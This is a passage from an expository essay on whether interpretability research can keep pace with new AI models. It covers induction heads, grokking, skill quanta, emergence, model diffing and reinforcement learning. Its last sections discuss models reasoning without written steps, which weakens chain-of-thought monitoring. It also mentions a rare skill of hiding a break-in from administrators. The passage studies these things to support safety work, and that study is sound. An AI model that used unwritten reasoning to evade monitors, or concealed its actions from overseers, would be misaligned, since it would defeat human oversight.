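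Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training to see when this circuit forms. They suspected that it accounts for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better the more of it the model has read. They measured that ability by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) at two places in a text:

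in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The score measures how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, it stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. Because loss is a negative logarithm of probability, a score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 50% more probability at the 500th position than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covered only 1 or 2% of training for large models. This is a phase change, a rapid shift during training in what a network can do or how it does it.

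The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Induction heads and in-context learning may emerge together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. Models with one layer normally never form induction heads and learn little from context. When the researchers altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models went through the phase change too, and deeper models went through it earlier. The researchers also disabled individual attention heads in small models. In those built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning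 came from induction heads.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not disable heads in their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each to compare. Most models also have layers of neurons between the attention layers, which makes each head's contribution harder to measure. At the phase change, a large model might be learning to combine its layers in general, which would produce several new circuits at once. The researchers therefore say they have correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

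Later experiments on tiny models give very clear evidence of separate structures. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model whose behaviour is determined by 19 adjustable quantities. Three of them grow large during training and together make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the circuit formed as before, but slightly faster. A new structure can replace an old one as well as add to it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that in another small model, first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers early in training but stopped once the induction circuit had formed.

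Even induction heads can do more than one job in large models. Olsson and colleagues found some in a model with 13 billion weights that also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched each line of a made-up list to earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal. Someone who found that head by its copying could have mapped the copying correctly and missed the pattern matching.

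### A sudden ability with a gradual cause

An ability can appear suddenly even though the structure behind it has been growing for a long time. The clearest example is grokking, in which a model first memorizes answers and then, late in training, switches to a general rule.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, since 126 − 113 is 13. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

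The researchers worked out the method it had learned, which resembles the way some language models add by rotation. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle, combines them with the identities that students learn in trigonometry, and gives every possible answer c the score

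cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. In the sum above, for example, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998 with k = 14. The network separates the candidates by adding up their scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer, 13, scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

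Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this method. Performance got much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, but the loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

Once they knew the method, they could measure how much of it was in place at earlier points in training. One measure, restricted loss, is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the circuit improves. The other, excluded loss, is the network's error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network relies more on the circuit and less on memorized answers.

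Training went through three stages. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary losses on training and test pairs stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed its memorized answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. Weight decay, a rule that pushes weights towards zero during training, caused this change because the circuit could give the same answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

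For 8,000 passes while the circuit was forming, nobody could have noticed it from the network's answers alone. This suggests that researchers using interpretability could detect an ability before it shows up in tests. But Nanda and colleagues had to take apart the finished network to learn which five frequencies to watch, much as Gruber read Darwin's notebooks already knowing where they led. Nanda's team also says that their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come. Early warning is most plausible for a structure that researchers already know from a previous model.

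The addition circuit in this experiment did not form suddenly, but it is still a distinct structure, since the model loses the ability to add when researchers remove it.

### Counting skills

A large model might have a huge number of such structures. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that everything a model learns consists of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. This could explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even though some abilities seem to appear abruptly. The average would combine a huge number of small jumps.

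They also assume that frequency of use follows a power law, so that the share of predictions that need the kth most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1). Each missing skill costs the model a fixed amount whenever it is needed. The remaining loss, meaning the part that further learning could remove, is then the sum over all the skills that the model has not yet learned. After n skills, this is

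remaining loss ∝ (n + 1)^−(α+1) + (n + 2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α/α

To halve it, the model must increase its number of skills by a factor of 2^(1/α). If α is 0.5, the factor is 4. Assuming that every skill takes up the same number of weights, Michaud and colleagues estimated an α of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. That makes the factor about 4,200.

Anyone who wanted to map these skills would care a great deal about α. The theory implies the following figures for a model that had learned every skill:

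| α | Increase in skills needed to halve the remaining loss | Uses not covered by the 1,000 commonest skills | Uses not covered by the million commonest skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2.4% | 0.08% |
| 0.083 | about 4,200 times | 54% | 30% |

With the larger value, a catalogue of 1,000 skills would explain nearly everything the model does, but with the smaller one, even a million skills would leave almost a third unexplained.

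The theory supports both sides of the argument about interpretability. A model with ten times as many weights would have ten times as many skills, so 90% of its skills would be new. But the new skills would be rarely needed, and the remaining loss would fall by only 17%. A researcher who wanted to explain most of what the model does could therefore reuse most of the map of the smaller model. However, a rarely needed skill, such as hiding a break-in from a system's administrator, can still matter enormously.

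Michaud and colleagues conclude that if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta, and researchers could perhaps then rewrite each one as something like computer code.

### How well the theory fits real models

The theory works well on a task designed to suit it. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

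The pattern is much less tidy in language models. For a few tokens, loss drops sharply at one model size, but for most it falls at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several skills help to predict a typical token, much as several genes influence a person's height. That may be true, but gradual learning would look the same, so the theory is hard to test. They say that their riskiest assumption is that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

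They also looked for quanta directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If these groups are quanta, a plot of their sizes against their ranks, on logarithmic scales, should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but too imprecise to confirm it. A slope of −1.24 would make α 0.24, and halving the remaining loss would then take about 18 times as many skills, rather than 4,200 times as many.

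*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out another mismatch. The theory predicts fairly accurately how loss falls as models get larger, but it usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. A rival model, in which skills are learned one after another like falling dominoes, comes closer to published results but doesn't fully explain them either.

Researchers are still using and revising the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive how a model's loss depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text available. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add that some skills are easier to learn once a network has others. For example, a network can calculate x⁸ by squaring three times, so it will find x⁸ much easier once it can square. They estimate the time a network takes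 to learn a skill as

time ∝ difficulty given existing skills / frequency of use

In one test, a network learned 64 puzzles at different times, and its average loss fell over a stretch of training 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop for a single puzzle. The researchers then trained a small language-model-style network to turn digits into English number names. They recovered 13 candidate skills from its training record. The network acquired three of them almost immediately and the rest in distinct steps. A simplified model built from the candidate skills chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time.

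The order of learning could change, however. When Minniti and colleagues made combined puzzles much more common than the simpler ones they were based on, the network usually learned the combined ones directly. Two networks could therefore build the same ability in different ways. The researchers have not tried their method on language models trained on ordinary text, and they say it is unclear whether complex skills arise the same way there.

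### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. If abilities arrive this way, developers can't extend a trend to predict what the next model will do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the apparent jumps were caused by how researchers scored the answers.

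An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the skill behind it improves steadily. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit is 80%, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the time, and at 99%, it does so 90% of the time.

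Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites work in which sharp improvements persisted on continuous measures. It also reports that a model's loss in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, predicts its abilities better than its size does. If so, some of the apparent surprises came from plotting ability against model size instead of loss.

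Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, criticize both sides. They point out that most studies train only one model of each size, so nobody can tell how much of a jump is luck. Every training run depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

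The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60%, for instance, the most likely outcome switches from failure to success. A laboratory that trained one network of each size could see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth trend, depending on its random seeds. The odds themselves did change abruptly at a minimum size. Below it, no network could do the longer sums, and just above it, some did them very well. This minimum was smaller than the size at which most networks succeeded.

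The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so these jumps are not an artifact of the measure. They also found the split in real language models. They reset the last parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, some copies almost never gave a valid answer, while others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large learned the format consistently from the same mixture. This experiment tested only the ability to answer in the right form, and resetting part of a trained model is a much smaller change than training a new one from scratch.

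A grammar experiment has more direct consequences for interpretability. English speakers turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb, "can". Zhao and colleagues trained networks on sentences for which both rules give the same result, then tested them on sentences like this one, where the results differ. Most of the larger networks always followed the English rule, but some always followed the simpler one. Researchers who mapped one of these networks could therefore be completely wrong about another of the same size, trained on the same kind of data. Nobody knows how common this is in frontier models, because training even one of them 80 times would cost far too much.

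### Watching features form

Circuits like the one for modular addition take a lot of work to find. Another approach is to follow many features at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this with 32 saved copies of two Pythia models. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for all the copies together. If x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list of activations in the copy from step t, the crosscoder approximates it as

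x⁽ᵗ⁾ ≈ b⁽ᵗ⁾ + f₁d₁⁽ᵗ⁾ + f₂d₂⁽ᵗ⁾ + …

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are the same for every copy, but each copy has its own directions d. If a feature does not yet exist at step t, its direction at that step has a length near zero, so the length shows when the feature forms.

Some features were already present in the random initial weights, and these mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training. At about the same time, most features turned to directions nearly perpendicular to their old ones. A probe trained just before this point would probably have stopped working just after it. From then on the directions changed slowly, and most features lasted once they had formed.

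Ge and colleagues found that some features appeared abruptly and others grew gradually. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clearer thresholds in both training time and model size. The results may differ partly because the two studies measured this differently. Ge and colleagues' later copies of the model are as much as 14,000 training steps apart, so a feature that took 1,000 steps to form and one that took 10,000 could look equally sudden.

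Ge and colleagues' results also complicate the account of induction heads. In the larger model, features that record the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This is the order the two-step mechanism requires. But in Pythia's training, 10,000 to 100,000 steps is roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens, and Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form much earlier, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and features are not the same as heads. The basic circuit probably forms quickly and then develops for most of training. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanisms might keep changing even though the in-context learning score stayed flat.

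*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar change for grammar. Early features that respond to particular words are replaced by features for whole grammatical categories, and this continues after the model's accuracy stops improving. In such cases, a researcher who examined the model's internals only when tests showed a new ability would miss much of the change.

Tests can also date an ability too late. A language model ends with a readout, a set of weights that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. The score is h · w, where h is the list of activations and w is the readout's list of weights for that token. Between two copies of the model, the score changes by

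Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from a change in the activations, the second from a change in the readout, and the third from both together. Testing the model's answers can't distinguish the three terms.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a Pythia model from step 1,000 on the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model ranked "is" above "are", but applying the readout from the end of training to the same activations reversed the order. Simple probes could also be used to identify whether a subject was singular or plural from activations early in training, before the model's answers reflected it. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganized between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, when many of Ge and colleagues' features also began to form.

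He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, the models expressed the information sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Developers could therefore change when an ability appears to emerge by adjusting this learning speed, without making the finished model much better or worse. The in-context learning score also depends on the readout, but Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by where they direct attention as well, which does not depend on the readout. Their phase change is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of the readout.

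### Does the argument need separate pieces?

Some abilities clearly rest on separate structures. When researchers removed induction heads from small models and the addition circuit from Nanda's networks, the networks lost the corresponding abilities. But these are narrow skills in small networks, and nobody has shown that most of a large model's behavior divides up the same way. The finding that predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes suggests that much of that behavior depends on many structures at once.

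Zhao's two groups of networks are good evidence that a fully trained model can either have a skill or lack it. The evidence that structures form suddenly is much weaker. The addition circuit grew for thousands of passes before it showed in tests, and some of Pythia's features formed gradually. This matters for safety because researchers have some chance of catching a slow-growing structure early if they know what to look for.

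The argument that understanding will fall behind can hold even if new abilities don't arrive as separate structures. If abilities come from many overlapping structures that keep changing, there may be no meaningful number of structures to use in the backlog calculation, but the model could be even harder to explain. Interpretability researchers should hope that Michaud and colleagues are right that abilities are discrete, because people could work through a list of distinct skills.

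The long tail of rare skills is the more worrying part of their theory. If α is as low as 0.083, each improvement in a model depends on an enormous number of new skills that it seldom uses, and researchers who study its common behaviour will rarely come across them. The estimate depends on skills being discrete and taking up equal numbers of weights. The only direct attempt to measure how often a model uses each skill looked at 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model.

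## How much of each new model is new

If a new model contains mostly the same structures as the last one, researchers need to map only the differences. Michaud and colleagues' theory is ambiguous about how much would be new, because most of a much larger model's skills would be new but the model would seldom use those new skills. Much would carry over only if real models kept the old skills in a form that researchers could still recognize.

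### The same circuit in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed known circuits through the training of the Pythia models. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using copies saved over 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks that other researchers had already explained in other models: completing a sentence about Anna and Paul with the name that has appeared only once (the name task), choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and giving a later year for the end of a war that began in 1732.

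For each task and each saved copy, they estimated how much every connection between the model's components mattered. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The researchers studied the name task most closely. Its circuit includes heads that lead the model to copy the right name and heads that make repeated words less likely. They measured how much of each step ran through the expected heads. The share was above 70% for the heads that produce the answer and generally above 50% for the earlier steps. It stayed fairly stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

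However, the attention heads that performed particular functions changed during training. In the model with 160 million weights, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Late in training, the same model's main successor head, which raises the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function just as a head in another layer gained it. The model's performance hardly changed.

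Whether a finding carries over therefore depends on how researchers describe it. The description "the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one" was true for nearly the whole training run, while "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" was true for less than a tenth of it. A safety tool that monitored only that head would have stopped working without warning, but researchers could have repaired it without a new theory by running the same test on every head to find the one that had taken over.

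Finding an old structure again should be much cheaper than explaining a new one. Suppose researchers have mapped 1,000 structures, 900 of them recur in the next model, and finding one again takes a tenth of the work of mapping one from scratch. If the new model also has 100 new structures, the total work is

900 × 0.1 + 100 × 1 = 190

instead of 1,000. Almost half of it goes into finding what they already knew.

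Some details did not carry over. The larger models used a type of head in the name circuit that the model with 160 million weights did not, and circuits generally had more components in larger models. The heads that make repeated words less likely had hurt performance in the model where researchers first described the name circuit, but they helped in Pythia. Anyone relying on the earlier description would have expected removing those heads to improve Pythia's answers, when it would have made them worse.

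Tigges and colleagues think their results support the theory of Michaud and colleagues, because models of different sizes learned the same common skills after about the same amount of text. They also warn that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may show different trends. Similar training does not always produce the same algorithm, since some of Zhao's networks learned the wrong rule for forming questions while others did not.

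The researchers had to choose tasks that small models could already do, so they could show that old circuits survive in larger models but not how much else the larger models contain. The Pythia models also share a design and training data, whereas a company may change both from one frontier model to the next.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of universality. Under weak universality, models use the same algorithms but may encode them differently, as in Pythia. Under strong universality, their representations become alike, so tools built for one model would be easier to move to another.

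The best-known version of the strong claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models' representations become more similar as the models grow, even when one is trained on images and another on text, because they are all approaching the same statistical picture of the world.

To test this, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, and compare how each model arranges them. One measure finds the k nearest neighbours of every input in each model and counts how many the two models have in common. With n inputs, two unrelated models would share on average

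k/(n − 1)

of their neighbours. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, that is 1%, whatever the size of the models.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement at once, but their score for two unrelated models rises roughly in proportion to the number of activations in a layer, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also tend to get higher scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so a high score is much more likely to occur by chance.

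Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a train. They repeated the whole calculation on the shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "cello" and "viola" next to "violin", but at different distances.

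*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still showed convergence after the correction differ from the others both in what they compare and in whether they are local or global. The contrast between the two groups therefore does not settle what is converging.

If two models place the same concepts near each other, researchers might be able to recognize an old concept in a new model by the concepts around it. They still could not move a probe unchanged from one model to the other, because a probe depends on the exact directions of activity. Barez and colleagues warn that if only the weak kind of universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to others.

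### Comparing two models directly

When programmers receive a new version of a file, they usually run a program called diff to list the changed lines instead of reading the whole file. Model diffing attempts to do the same for two neural networks.

The main tool is the crosscoder, which Ge and colleagues used on saved copies of one model. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on an old model, A, and a new one, B, while both read the same text. Each feature then has one direction in the old model, dᴬ, and another in the new one, dᴮ, and researchers compare their lengths:

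share in B = |dᴮ| / (|dᴬ| + |dᴮ|)

A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only the new model has it, and a value near 0 suggests that the new model has lost it.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Google's small Gemma 2 2B model before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. The features they found only in the assistant included ones for false information, personal questions and several grounds for refusing a request. These additions make sense for a chat assistant, and the researchers confirmed that such features affected its behaviour.

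They also found that the usual kind of crosscoder reports many features as new when both models have them. One cause is the penalty that keeps feature strengths low. Suppose a feature is fully active and its true size in one of the models is m. If the crosscoder gives it a direction of length a, the squared error is (m − a)² and the penalty is λa, where λ sets how strict the penalty is. The sum of the two is lowest when

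a = m − λ/2, or a = 0 if m is below λ/2

If λ is 0.4, a feature of size 1 in the new model and 0.15 in the old one gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. It then looks entirely new, even though the old model had a weak version of it.

The other cause is that the crosscoder may split a concept the models share into two features, one for each model. The penalty does not discourage this, because it depends on the total length of the directions, which is the same either way. Minder and colleagues reduced both problems by limiting how many features could be active instead of penalizing their strength. One shared feature counts less toward that limit than two separate ones.

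These artefacts make a new model look newer than it is, but a crosscoder can also make it look less new than it is. The crosscoder has a limited number of features and learns the ones that reduce its error most. An ability that the model seldom uses hardly affects the error, so it may not get a feature. If the tail of rare skills is as long as Michaud and colleagues estimated, a crosscoder could miss much of what is new.

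The Gemma comparison was also an easy case, because the assistant was trained starting from the older model's weights. If a successor is instead trained from new random weights, researchers can still train a crosscoder on the pair, since this only requires running both models on the same text. But more of the differences will probably be hard to interpret.

### Does reinforcement learning add machinery?

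Much of the recent improvement in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, the program checks the results, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If this mostly teaches the model to make better use of abilities it already has, a map of the internal structures of the base model (the model before this training) would cover most of the finished model.

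Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt,

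pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Setting a high k, the number of attempts per problem, therefore reveals abilities that a model has but seldom uses.

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given many. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the first-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

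A made-up example shows how both can happen. A base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 1% to 30%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

To check whether the base models had guessed the right answers, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. They got similar results for programming, where passing a whole set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

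Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model, so the base model could easily have written them. This check covered only two problems.

In distillation, a weaker model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each had. The researchers conclude that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning, as practised then, did not.

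These results concern answers, and a base model could reach the same answer through different circuits. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened on activations instead. They identified recurring kinds of reasoning in models trained to think at length, then used steering vectors to switch on the corresponding behaviour in base models at suitable moments. This closed up to 91% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and thinking models, without changing any weights and while steering only 12% of tokens. That is good evidence that the base models already had most of the machinery these problems require. They lacked a way to use it at the right moments, so the experiment supplied the timing.

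Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that, across ten models and seven training algorithms, reinforcement learning altered only 5 to 30% of the weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. Training only the altered weights produced almost the same model as training all of them.

The small percentage is only weak evidence that little in the model is new. In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million, more than twice as many as in the entire Pythia model that contained the complete name circuit. The changes were also spread over nearly every part of the network. By changing that many weights, reinforcement learning could build a lot of new structure or make old circuits work together in new ways, and a count of altered weights cannot distinguish the two.

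Other work contradicts Yue's conclusion. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and found that it solved some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

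A curriculum might matter because reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce. Yue and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem in their own training runs. If the model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, at least one of the eight solutions is correct only 0.8% of the time, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. If the model first masters easier problems, its chance on the hard one may rise enough for learning to begin. By repeating this process, reinforcement learning could gradually build something that the base model had almost no chance of producing.

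The two sets of results are compatible if short training mostly selects among existing abilities and long training adds to them. Shone and Dunlap's finding that further training reused functions that neurons already had fits this account of short training. The effect of long training is more relevant to frontier models. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that larger-scale training, and practice at tasks with many steps in an environment, might produce new reasoning. AI agents need that kind of practice, so the results on short mathematics training are a poor basis for assuming that an agent contains little that its base model lacked.

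### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Even if reinforcement learning added nothing, developers would still replace the base model from time to time. A better base model seems to be one of the main reasons AI systems can do more unwritten reasoning, meaning intermediate steps a model computes without putting them into text.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested had managed problems of about six minutes at most. Both times are estimates, but estimation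 errors alone are unlikely to explain an almost sevenfold increase. Anthropic found a similar improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2, as Lindsey reported.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models reason better without written steps if their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that text prediction and reasoning without written steps improve together, and asks every frontier laboratory to publish how the two are related in its own models.

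Better prediction is the basic aim of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid this effect by skipping an optional stage. But the finding doesn't show what has changed inside the models, since longer unwritten reasoning could come from new structures or from longer chains of old ones.

Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas and then Austin, without writing "Texas". A stronger model might go on to identify the river that runs through Austin, and then the sea it flows into. In an ordinary model, information passes through each layer once. A fact needed for a later step has to be available in a later layer, so longer chains may require extra copies of structures that already exist elsewhere. Researchers would have to find these copies, but would have little new to explain about them.

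A looped transformer, by contrast, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. Such a model could look up Texas on one pass, Austin on the next and the river on the third, using the same weights each time, so the number of structures need not grow. But a researcher who had mapped what each layer does on a single pass would still have to work out how the passes combine, and a tool designed for one pass per token could miss most of the reasoning.

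Better models may also have invented methods with no written equivalent. The small networks that added numbers by rotating angles did not use the method children learn at school. A frontier model solving a 40-minute problem may do something equally unfamiliar, in which case researchers looking for the steps in a student's solution would not find them.

The link with perplexity slightly favours gradual growth over a single invention, because unwritten reasoning improves along with prediction in general. But this evidence is weak, because perplexity is an average over many tokens and one important new structure might barely affect it. A more direct test would be to give an old and a new model problems that both can solve without writing out their reasoning, then problems that only the new one can solve that way, and look for the intermediate steps with the same tool. If researchers found about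 as many of the steps in the harder problems, the new model would probably be doing more of the same kind of reasoning. If it kept reaching the right answer but the tool didn't find the steps, they would have reason to suspect a new method.

### What a lasting tool would have to do

In a discussion of the sharp left turn, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that interpretability tools have to keep working when developers change a model's architecture or training, and when the model's own concepts change while it is running. He wants them to do so without much new work each time. In the terms of the earlier calculation, he wants finding an old structure again to take almost no effort, even in a very different system.

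The tests that Tigges and colleagues used to find name-copying heads come fairly close to measuring how much of a new model is new within the Pythia family. They would not work on a model without attention heads. Crosscoders depend less on the architecture, but researchers have to train a new one for every pair of models. Neither method is designed to detect concepts that change while a model is running. If an AI agent developed a new way of thinking about a problem during a week of work, comparing its weights from before and after would not reveal it, because they would be the same.

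Wentworth himself proposes proving theorems about which structures training will favour in almost any architecture, and which concepts any good model of the world should contain. With such theorems, researchers would know what their tools should look for before anyone had trained the next model. The surviving agreement between different networks about neighbours is mildly encouraging for this approach, since it suggests that they pick out some of the same relations. But because the distances do not agree, it is harder to believe that the networks share exactly the same set of concepts.

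He adds two conditions that high carry-over alone would not meet. Researchers need a dependable link between a structure and what it stands for, because a loose correlation might break in the next model. They also need some guarantee that no important reasoning bypasses the structures they can recognize. Otherwise a tool could keep finding all the old structures in a new model while the model's decisions depended on something else.

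Wentworth also points out that people can understand each of a hundred parts without understanding the system they make up. Neural networks, for example, are hard to understand even though a single neuron does very simple arithmetic. A looped model that ran familiar lookups fifty times in a row could have a carry-over of 100% by any count of its structures and still form completely new plans.

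## How much of a large model has been explained, and at what cost

Researchers have to find a model's parts before they can explain how those parts work together. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to list the features in their commercial models, and both could estimate how much they had missed.

### What the autoencoders of 2024 missed

Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had room for 34 million features, but only about 12 million were ever active. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations.

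Sonnet could name every London borough, and individual streets in many of them, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the training text. An autoencoder with N working features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in N tokens, so finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion features. The researchers concluded that a full list would require far more computing power than training the model did.

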